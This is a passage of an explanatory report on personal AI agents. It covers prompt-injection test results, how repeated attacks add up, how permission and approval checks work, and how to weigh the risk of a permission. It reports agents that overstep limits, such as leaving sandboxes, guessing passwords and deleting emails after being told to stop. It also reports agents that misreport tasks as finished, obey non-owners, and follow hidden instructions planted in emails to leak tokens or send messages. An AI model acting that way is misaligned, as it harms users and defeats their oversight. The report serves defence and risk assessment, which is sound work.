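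Scores also go out of date. Opus 5's result in Gray Swan's test rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started testing with the filters that can switch models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

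Choosing a model by its score is hard because two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own tests, malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files worked 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions, and 2.94% against Luna. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. The two tests use different attacks, and nobody knows which set is closer to what a user's inbox will receive.

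Companies also choose what to test. VentureBeat found that the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connections to other apps, and only attacks OpenAI already knew about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in it, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves. If so, pasting a suspicious email into the chat to ask whether it is a scam could be riskier than it used to be. Cheaper models also tend to resist injections less well. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 is much better at this than its predecessor but worse than larger Claude models. This matters most to OpenClaw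 users, who pick the model themselves and have good reason to pick a cheap one.

### What repetition does to a small chance

An attack with a 1% success rate will probably work at least once if the attacker tries it 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one success. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

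Lower success rates make attacks much harder. Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 worked in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 7% chance of at least one success, and an attacker would need nearly 1,000 attempts for an even chance. A thousand emails cost very little to send, though a user or an email provider might well notice that many.

Attempts are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next will succeed. Readers can check whether this holds because some published tests report the chance of success both on one attempt and over many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives both figures for a late-2025 model, and VentureBeat gives them for its successor when operating a computer without safeguards.

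| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the danger in all four cases, probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others are nearly immune. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 2,800 attempts on Claude Fable 5 as it operated a computer, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and 2.5% of the attempts worked. In eight of the scenarios, none did. If every attempt had had the same 2.5% chance, at least one would have worked in almost every scenario. An attacker who has failed 50 times against someone's agent has probably met a resistant set-up, so the next 50 attempts are likely to fail too. Users can't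 easily tell which kind of set-up they have.

Attempts may also not be independent because an attacker who sees how an agent responds can improve the next message. Irarrázaval's public challenge made this harder by instructing the agent not to reply. If the 6,000 failed emails had been independent, they would put the success rate below about 0.05% per email. But the agent suspected a security exercise after about 500 of them, which may partly explain why it resisted the rest. The first 500 alone put the rate below only about 0.6%.

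Attempts against different users are even less independent. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it, if the attack works on that kind of agent. Users of a popular product could therefore go years without trouble and then suffer losses in the same week, so a product's clean record would be little guide to its future.

### Two tests with working accounts

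*Agents of Chaos* describes a test closer to ordinary use than benchmarks, which put agents in artificial situations for a few minutes at a time. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model with openly available weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

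The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, fell for false identities and ran destructive commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. It eventually offered to reset its whole email set-up instead, asked the researcher rather than its owner to confirm, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail and never properly checked that the secret was gone.

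The agents made mistakes even when nobody attacked them. When told to "check your email and respond when appropriate", one agent kept answering messages it had already answered, and the team spent several days refining the instruction.

The conditions were harsher than most users would create. The agents had unrestricted use of their machines' command lines and could rewrite their own instructions, and the researchers let strangers talk to them on Discord, against OpenClaw's security advice. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, so the ten breaches don't give a probability of failure. The results apply best to agents that take messages from people other than their owner, which includes any agent that answers email.

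Okta, a company that sells identity management, ran more targeted tests on OpenClaw. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) examines what agents running on different models do with passwords and login tokens. In the most alarming test, which involved no attacker, an agent was asked to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, and it entered every credential it held, including passwords, in the email address box. But that agent ran on a small model built to operate without the usual restrictions, which few people would choose for their own accounts.

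Better-known models did better, though not reliably. Claude models often recognised a suspicious request and stayed cautious afterwards. One agent handed over a token for a test Gmail account when asked, then immediately warned that this was a security risk and that the token should be revoked. In another test, Kirk and Daly assumed that the user had given an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 full access to the computer, and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account used to control the agent. The attacker obtained a login token through a series of indirect requests.

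In that last test, the agent couldn't distinguish the attacker from its owner. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would follow instructions from its owner's account, so the user's best protection is a strong login on the messaging app. Okta reports single tests without success rates, and its findings favour the kind of product it sells. Its main advice still holds, because an agent can't reveal a secret it never had. The password storage in Muse and dots works on the same principle.

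### How often agents make mistakes unprompted

No single error rate covers the mistakes agents make without being tricked, because tasks range in difficulty from adding a dentist appointment to rearranging a family holiday. Companies have mostly measured one type of mistake, in which an agent does something drastic or goes beyond what its user allowed.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's April 2026 figures for that model. Accidental data deletions had fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, and users could recover the data in about half of cases. When the model should have asked for confirmation in tests, it did so 94% of the time overall and almost always before payments and important messages. Mowshowitz worries about situations that nobody thought to test.

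In tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, later models overstepped their limits less often. OpenAI tested how often models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed environment they were supposed to stay inside, and gave them tasks that mostly couldn't be solved without leaving it. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

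These tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in normal use should be lower. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, and it saw Fable 5.1 work around a restriction to do what the user wanted in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). A long task can take 50 completions or more, so at a rate of 0.01% this could happen in up to about one long task in 200. Rare cases can still be serious for someone who has connected an account. During one evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A bank that saw an agent do this might lock the customer's account.

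The improvement may be a little smaller than it looks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

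None of this measures the ordinary mistakes that users complain about, such as a wrong date or a wrong size. The best evidence on those is a user's own experience with the same kind of task. Someone whose agent has made 50 restaurant bookings without a mistake can be fairly confident that it gets fewer than about 6% of them wrong, as long as the product and the restaurants' websites stay the same. After only five correct bookings, the user would still know very little about the error rate.

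### Have private users lost money?

The best-documented losses to private users are small, and none involved an attacker. They include the $31.43 grocery order, an overnight computing bill of about $20, and the bank balances that Shane Mac's agent posted to his colleagues. The reports about agents in American bank accounts established no losses. In February 2026, Martin Fowler knew of no major breach through an email agent.

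The evidence on attacks comes mainly from people testing defences. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a test at OpenAI, which makes the Atlas browser, that showed such an attack can work, though no money was stolen. An automated attacker planted an email containing hidden instructions in a test inbox. When the browser's agent went through the inbox on a routine task, it followed the instructions and sent a message that its user hadn't requested.

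The list may be short because attacks on ordinary people's agents are rare. If thieves had robbed one in 10,000 of Muse's first 10 million users through the agent, there would be about 1,000 victims, and some would surely have told a journalist. If they had robbed one in a million, the ten victims could easily have gone unheard. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against widespread theft but not against occasional theft. The record also covers only a few months for Muse and dots, and many of their users may never have connected anything worth stealing.

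Victims also may not know what happened. A tricked agent can delete the email that would have warned its user, and a payment it makes can look like the customer's own. A bank might record the loss as a shared password. Stolen information is even harder to detect, because nothing goes missing. Under-reporting probably hides more leaks than thefts of money, since people tend to notice when money is gone.

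Criminals may have better options for now. A prompt injection works only if the target uses an agent, the agent has useful permissions, and the attack can fool the agent's model. Muse's 2.5 million daily users are fewer than one in 100 people in the United States and Canada. An ordinary phishing email can also catch people who don't use agents, so a thief who wants bank logins has little reason to target only those who do.

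Successful attacks on private users have probably been rare, mainly because there were few agents worth attacking. Agents become more attractive targets as more people connect email and bank accounts to them, while better defences make attacks less likely to succeed. Nobody yet knows which will matter more. The companies that make the agents are best placed to find out. Anthropic already runs software across many of its products that inspects what an agent reads and flags text resembling an injection. Counting how often it flags real users' email, excluding false alarms, would give a much better estimate of attack frequency than counting the victims who have spoken up.

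## Does asking the user first keep an agent in check?

If an agent needed its user's consent for every action, a mistake or prompt injection could do damage only if the user approved the action. Many people say in surveys that they want this control, and products such as Muse and dots offer some of it. This safeguard fails if the agent acts without asking or the user approves a request without checking it.

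### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of an agent acting without asking involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she had OpenClaw suggest what to archive or delete in a small test inbox. This worked well for weeks, so she gave it access to her real inbox too. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction, which asked for suggestions and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

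The real inbox was much bigger than the test inbox. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when the record of an agent's work gets too long, the software condenses it, a process called compaction. Yue's instruction was in that record, and she says the agent lost it during compaction. The test inbox had presumably never been big enough to trigger this, so the problem couldn't have shown up in her weeks of successful testing.

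The agent started moving every email from before February 15 to the trash, except those on its list of messages to keep. Yue was watching on her phone, and at 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She had to run to her Mac mini to shut the program down. The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to Dataconomy. She may have been able to recover them from the trash.

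Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue calling this a "rookie mistake" caused by overconfidence. But she had taken more care than many users would. Before the accident, she deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. Afterwards she wondered whether she had missed one, so compaction may not be the whole explanation.

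The agent then apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. But this was another instruction to the model, like the one that had just failed. OpenClaw's developers made a sturdier change by adding phrases that make the software halt the agent. The notes for a test version dated February 24, the day after Yue's post, list new phrases including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase has to be the whole message, though, and the notes don't list Yue's "Stop don't do anything", so it would help users to learn one of the listed phrases in advance.

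### Told rules and enforced rules

An instruction to the agent, such as Yue's, is text for the model to read. The model may misunderstand it, a prompt injection may override it, and compaction may remove it from the model's context. Card caps and read-only permissions are enforced by software outside the model, so they still apply if the model forgets them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that 12 enforced the user's limits through fixed software checks or by asking the user, rather than letting a model decide.

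Approval requests can work either way. If the user merely tells the agent to ask first, the model decides when to ask. An enforced request works like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting 40 emails.
2. The software holds the action and looks up the user's setting for it, which may be "allow", "ask" or "never".
3. If the setting is "ask", the software shows the user the action and waits.
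4. If the user agrees, the software runs that exact action. If any detail changes, it should ask again.
5. If the user refuses, the software tells the model, which can propose something else.

With this check on deletions, an agent that had lost Yue's instruction would have sent a request to her phone and waited. But an agent may keep going after the user refuses. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another method, and couldn't tell whether it stayed within the limit. Unlike a refusal, which blocks one action, a "never" setting blocks every action of the same type.

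It can be hard to tell from a product's settings which type of rule it uses. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they used ChatGPT as a chatbot, it asked before every action that needed permission. In agent mode, where it worked in its own remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking. Claude created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. When they asked why, it replied that their request had implied permission. Claude has since gained an "Always ask" setting for some tools.

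Users can run a harmless test by asking the agent to send an email to their own address and adding that it needn't check with them first. If a request for approval still appears, the software is probably enforcing it. If none appears, the model may be deciding when to ask.

### What does the user need to see?

An approval request is useful only if the user can spot a problem in it. For an email, they need to see every recipient's full address, the full text and any attachments. For a purchase, they need to see the seller, the items, the total with delivery, and whether the payment will repeat. They also need to know whether they can undo the action, so they can decide how carefully to read the rest.

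The details shown in an approval request should come from the software's record of the action, because a confused or hijacked agent may describe a payment wrongly. The user would then approve something other than what happens.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the details help. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a limit that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

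| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The earlier steps matter because a bad request can look normal. In one of the study's examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only", but a prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into the file. The agent then asks to send the file, which looks ordinary, to the approved auditor. Only the last design shows that the agent built the attachment from the full invoices.

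Only 20 people used each design, so the difference between the last two could be chance. The overall fall in the share of bad requests approved, from 55% to 24%, is much larger. But about half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which should have kept them alert, and they still approved almost a quarter of the bad ones with the best design. At home, bad requests are rare and people have less reason to look for them. Better information also doubled the time per decision.

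### Do users read the requests?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry, a group much like the users of personal agents. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

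People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven actions. This overstates the problem a little, because 30 of 34 people agreed to a phone call to confirm the flight, which few would regret. Without the call, the figure is about a third. Some people may also have wanted a lounge pass, and no real money was at stake. Still, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and tiredness is unlikely to explain it because they had only 18 requests to read.

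Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. The large measurements come from coding agents, which can send a programmer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests are harmless.

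In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative to approval requests. But if the results are roughly right, fatigue is only part of the problem, because about five in six testers didn't refuse the command even early in a session.

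Claude Code's users don't approve everything automatically. They rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before it started work. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than computer commands, because plans are easier to understand and leave more room for personal preference.

Experience seems to make people more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at programmers who review code written by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first, although the code changes were no smaller. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions.

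Some of this may be trust that the agents had earned. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the job. Unclear requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the user had seen a request that didn't make clear what the command would do to their files.

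A personal agent probably asks for approval less often than a coding agent, and most people can judge an email more easily than a line of code, so its users should do better than Anthropic's testers. But an agent that asks ten times a day still sends 50 requests in a working week, and nearly all of them will be fine.

### Letting another model approve

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic had a second model approve actions for the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this as a preview in March. In August it became the default for Claude Code subscribers on individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began making it the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

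Before a potentially risky action runs, the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions to judge whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. Nor does it receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which may contain prompt injections. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

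Anthropic's main argument is that the second model caught 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, while the testers caught 13.6%. Agents can also work longer without interruption, and Anthropic says business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Many programmers had already given up on approval requests, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with every check switched off. For those users, auto mode is clearly safer than what they had. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that people leave running for hours.

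Anthropic's earlier test had worse results. The second model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Everyday requests are easy to misread in this way. For example, "Clear out my inbox" could mean archiving old newsletters or deleting them.

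Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. Auto mode's second model almost certainly does better than someone who taps "approve" without looking, but it may well do worse than a person who gets three requests a day and reads them all.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* gives similar advice to ordinary users. The newer version of this browser agent approves actions automatically by default, but Anthropic suggests that users watch it closely, or switch back to manual approval, for anything involving money, important files or messages in their name. In every mode, Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete messages, and it needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information on a website.

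### Asking less often

Agents could also reduce approval fatigue by asking only before actions the user can't undo, following the reversibility principle from Product Hunt. Each request would then be more likely to matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests adding stronger warnings or a second confirmation for irreversible actions.

Asking the user first works only if the software can tell which actions need approval. Yan built a program that used a model to sort agents' tools by what they do, such as spending, sending or deleting. When Yan simulated rules blocking a whole category, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. It is also easy to misclassify reading as reversible, even though a leak can't be undone.

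An agent can also ask about several actions at once. The older version of Claude's browser agent shows a plan with the websites it will visit and the approach it will take, and the user approves the whole plan. The user makes only one decision, but agrees to some actions before their details exist. A plan to "reply to the landlord", for example, doesn't include the wording of the reply. The agent could instead write 20 replies and present them all at the end. The user could then see every word, but would be tempted to skim.

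In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of such checks by having 48 people supervise simulated agents that made mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person tried checking only at the end and checking at a few points chosen by a formula to save time. Checking at those points cut the average task from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of people preferred it. Almost nobody would want to check every step. "I'd rather do it myself," said one participant in an earlier part of the study.

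Nearly all the time saved came from catching early mistakes before the agent built on them. When the mistake came late in the task, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. More reliable agents need fewer checks to save time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, compared with about 90% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time. But the people in this experiment could fix any mistake by having the agent redo the work, which isn't possible with an email it has already sent.

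An agent can avoid interrupting the user by announcing what it will do and going ahead after a countdown unless the user cancels. Yan suggests this for reversible actions, but didn't test it. A ten-minute hold on deletions would probably have saved Yue's emails, since she noticed the problem and needed only a few minutes to reach her computer. It wouldn't have helped someone who was asleep, because the deletions would go ahead without a response. For payments, it is safer to refuse by default, as the NewCore gateway did with any request nobody approved within three minutes, but an agent working overnight would then get stuck. Neither type of delay suits urgent actions, such as using a login code before it expires or booking the last table at a restaurant.

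The agent can also check itself. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on harmful tasks, pausing them just before the final click and asking them whether to submit or stop. The question lowered the rate of harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and reduced performance on legitimate tasks by less than 3 points. It helped most when the warning sign was on the current page, and made almost no difference when the agent had read it several steps earlier in an email. Users who see only the final page before approving an action can also miss earlier warning signs, so the approval request should include the original instruction and the earlier steps.

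### What checking costs the user

Yan compared three ways of giving permission over the same simulated day:

| How the agent got permission | Requests | User's time | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18 | 142 s | 40% |
| A model allowed some and asked about the rest | 10 | 120 s | 46% |
| The user set rules in advance | 11 | 129 s, including setup | 60% |

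The second model passed all seven of the unrequested actions to the user, and people then approved nearly half of them. A check that leaves the decision to the user depends on how closely the user pays attention, whereas Claude's auto mode blocks the action first.

The rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't explain why this group approved more than the others. Its members felt as much in control as everyone else.

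The people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At ten requests a day, that comes to eight hours a year. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best design read each request for 33 seconds, which would take about 33 hours a year at the same rate. If the agent saves two minutes per action, checking that carefully uses up just over a quarter of the time saved. If it saves only 30 seconds, the user would be quicker doing the job alone. A user with limited patience is therefore better off letting the agent do small, reversible jobs without asking, and reading requests carefully when they involve payments or messages to other people.

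A "never" rule takes no time after the user has set it, and it doesn't depend on the user's attention. It can also block something useful, as it did 11 times in Yan's study. But in the private-data category, every action went beyond the user's request, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything the user had asked for. Only 10 of 35 people chose it. Some of the others had said before the day began that the assistant should never do a particular thing, but then set the rule to "ask". When the assistant asked, they agreed in 24 of 56 cases.

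## How can a person work out whether a permission is worth it?

A permission is worth granting if its help each month is worth more than it costs, including the average monthly loss from things going wrong. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there is no reliable estimate of how often ordinary users' agents are attacked. But users can work out how likely a loss would have to be before the permission was no longer worth granting, and sometimes that is enough to decide.

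### The sum for one permission

It is easiest to take one permission at a time:

monthly value = time saved + money saved − supervision − set-up and running costs − expected losses

To find the expected losses, the user lists each bad outcome, multiplies its chance of happening in a month by what it would cost after refunds, and adds up the results. The user also puts a dollar value on their time. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, a study of why people ignore security advice, Herley (2009) used twice the US minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. Someone who earns $50 an hour shouldn't automatically value their time at $50, because few people can turn four spare minutes into paid work.

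Supervising an agent includes redoing some of its work as well as checking it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a formula for workers that counts both. Suppose a bill takes six minutes to pay by hand. With an agent, the user spends half a minute asking and a minute checking. If the agent gets one bill in ten wrong and the user catches 80% of those mistakes, redoing those payments by hand adds about half a minute per bill on average. The total is about two minutes, so the agent saves about four.

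The remaining 2% of bills go out wrong, and their cost belongs under expected losses. Longer checks would catch more of these mistakes. If the user spent three minutes on each bill and caught 95% of the mistakes, 0.5% of bills would go out wrong. At $15 an hour, the extra time costs about 52 cents a bill, so it is worth spending if a missed mistake costs more than about $35 on average.

Here is an illustrative month for someone whose agent makes 15 such payments:

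| Item | Value per month |
|---|---|
| Time the payments would take by hand (90 minutes) | $22.50 |
| Lower prices that the agent finds | $2.00 |
| Asking, checking and redoing (30 minutes) | −$7.50 |
| Set-up (two hours, spread over a year) | −$2.50 |
| Extra running costs | −$4.50 |
| Net benefit before losses | $10.00 |

A subscription the user would pay for anyway doesn't belong in the table, but per-token fees do, and they can rise suddenly. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a simple query that cost as much as several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching the same file. A bill like that is another possible loss unless prepaid credit caps it.

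A cheaper model may make more mistakes. Wang pays for an expensive one because he thinks any mistake would cost him far more than the difference in price. Whether he is right depends on what the agent can access. If a cheaper model saves $5 a month but the agent could lose $8,000, raising the monthly chance of that loss by 1 in 1,600 cancels the saving.

### How likely would a loss have to be?

The break-even probability is the monthly chance of a loss at which the permission is worth exactly nothing:

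break-even probability = monthly net benefit ÷ loss

Suppose the agent in the example could do the same $10 worth of jobs with a card that holds $100 or with the login to a bank account that holds $8,000. These figures are also illustrative:

| What could happen | Loss after refunds | Break-even chance per month |
|---|---|---|
| The card's whole balance goes | $100 | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| The bank account's whole balance goes, with no refund | $8,000 | 0.125%, or 1 in 800 |
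| The same, but the bank refunds all except $50 after ten hours of the user's time | $200 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

If the chance of losing the card's balance were 10% a month, about 72% of users would lose it at least once in a year. Few people expect a risk that high, so they can easily justify the card without knowing the true risk. To justify the bank login, a user has to believe that the chance of losing everything is below about 1.5% a year, and there is little evidence for or against that.

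A refund makes the break-even risk for the bank login 40 times higher, so whether the login is worth it depends heavily on how the law treats the payment. Someone who expects a refund half the time can use the average of the losses with and without one, $4,100, which gives a break-even risk of about 1 in 400.

If the agent also makes small mistakes, the user can accept less risk of a large one. Wasting $20 every ten months costs an average of $2 a month, which cuts the net monthly benefit from $10 to $8. The break-even chance of the $8,000 loss then falls from 1 in 800 to 1 in 1,000 a month.

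The $10 figure may overstate the benefit for many people. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the median amount people offered to pay to automate a task was $5 a month, which would halve the break-even to 1 in 1,600. Only about one offer in 20 was above $60, and at $60 the break-even would be about 1 in 130. People made those offers for whole tasks, not for permissions, but the range shows how much the answer depends on the person.

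The user should also compare the permission with the next-safest way to get the same help. In this example, the card does everything the bank login does, so the login adds risk and no benefit. If the login made possible one more job worth $2 a month, the user should weigh that $2, not the full $10, against the $8,000. The break-even would be 1 in 4,000.

### From drafted to sent email

The same method works for a user deciding whether to let an agent send email without approval. Suppose the agent already drafts 60 routine replies a month, and the user takes 20 seconds to read and send each one. Automatic sending would save 20 minutes a month, worth $5. The time the agent saves by writing the replies doesn't count, because the user already saves that time without giving the agent permission to send.

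| What a bad email does (illustrative) | Cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an apology and a correction | $10 | One every two months, or 1 email in 120 |
| Loses a small client or makes an expensive promise | $500 | 1% a month, or 1 email in 6,000 |
| Sends private records to a thief | $10,000 | 0.05% a month, or 1 month in 2,000 |

Each row uses the whole $5, so the user can't accept all three risks at those rates. One apology every four months would use up half of the $5, which would halve the other two break-even figures.

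Only the risk that a permission adds counts against it. A user who skims an agent's email drafts before approving them would have sent some of the bad ones anyway. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action still let through 40% of the ones they hadn't asked for. Someone who checks drafts that carelessly gets only 60% of the possible protection, so letting the agent send email automatically adds less risk for them than for a careful reader. But the careful reader probably spends longer on each draft, and so would save more time by no longer checking them.

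The user can compromise by letting the agent send only routine replies without review. If 40 of the 60 replies only confirm appointments with people the user knows, sending those automatically saves $3.33 of the $5. The user still reads the 20 replies most likely to contain a promise or a private detail. An attacker could still use prompt injection to misuse the agent's permission to send, unless software outside the model restricts the recipients and the wording.

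### What a clean record can show

A year without trouble does not show that the risk is low. If the chance of a serious failure is *p* every month, independent of other months, the chance of *n* clean months in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest monthly rate consistent with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level.

A clean year therefore rules out only monthly rates above about 25% (22% by the exact formula). Thirty clean months would lower the limit to 10%, the break-even rate for the $100 card. A user would need about 2,400 clean months, or 200 years, to rule out rates above 1 in 800, the break-even rate for the bank account.

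The true rate may be far below the limit, but the user's own record can't establish that, so any confidence about the bank login has to come from elsewhere, such as published tests. A product with 2,400 users accumulates 2,400 months of use every month, though these months aren't independent if one attack can hit all the users. The user's own record is much more useful for ordinary mistakes, because the user can count tasks instead of months.

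The agent also changes while its track record builds up. Zheng and colleagues report that a three-month audit of OpenClaw found an average of three to five new security issues per release. They advise waiting three to five days before installing an update that only adds features, installing security fixes immediately, and checking the security settings again afterwards. Attackers change their methods too, so months without problems two years ago are weak evidence about next month's risk.

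A user learns far more about the risk from one serious failure than from a month without one. At a rate of 1 in 800 a month, about 1.5% of users would have a serious failure in their first year. A user whose agent tries to empty the account in month five, and whose bank stops it, therefore has good reason to think the true rate is higher. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. That makes sense after an attempt to empty an account, but a misspelt name is almost no evidence about the risk of theft.

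Experiments suggest that experience makes people too relaxed about rare losses. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by clicking buttons and seeing results. The students who clicked typically did so only about 15 times per problem, and across all the problems 78% of them saw the rare result less often than its odds would predict.

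People can keep giving rare results too little weight even after a lot of experience. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), people made hundreds of choices and saw the result of both options each time. In the second half of the experiment, they still chose a 10% chance of losing 40 points over a certain loss of 4 points 79% of the time, although the average loss was the same. They gave somewhat more weight to a rare result when it was also the worst one possible, but still not enough.

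The stakes were small and a 10% chance is much higher than 1 in 800, so these results don't measure how agent users behave. But they fit Wang's experience of wanting to give his agent more access as the benefits added up. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) cites earlier research in which telling people the odds led them to give rare events more weight, especially if they had little experience. This is a reason to work out the break-even and write it down before connecting an account, because months of good service will make the same figure seem less important.

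### Permissions that are worse together

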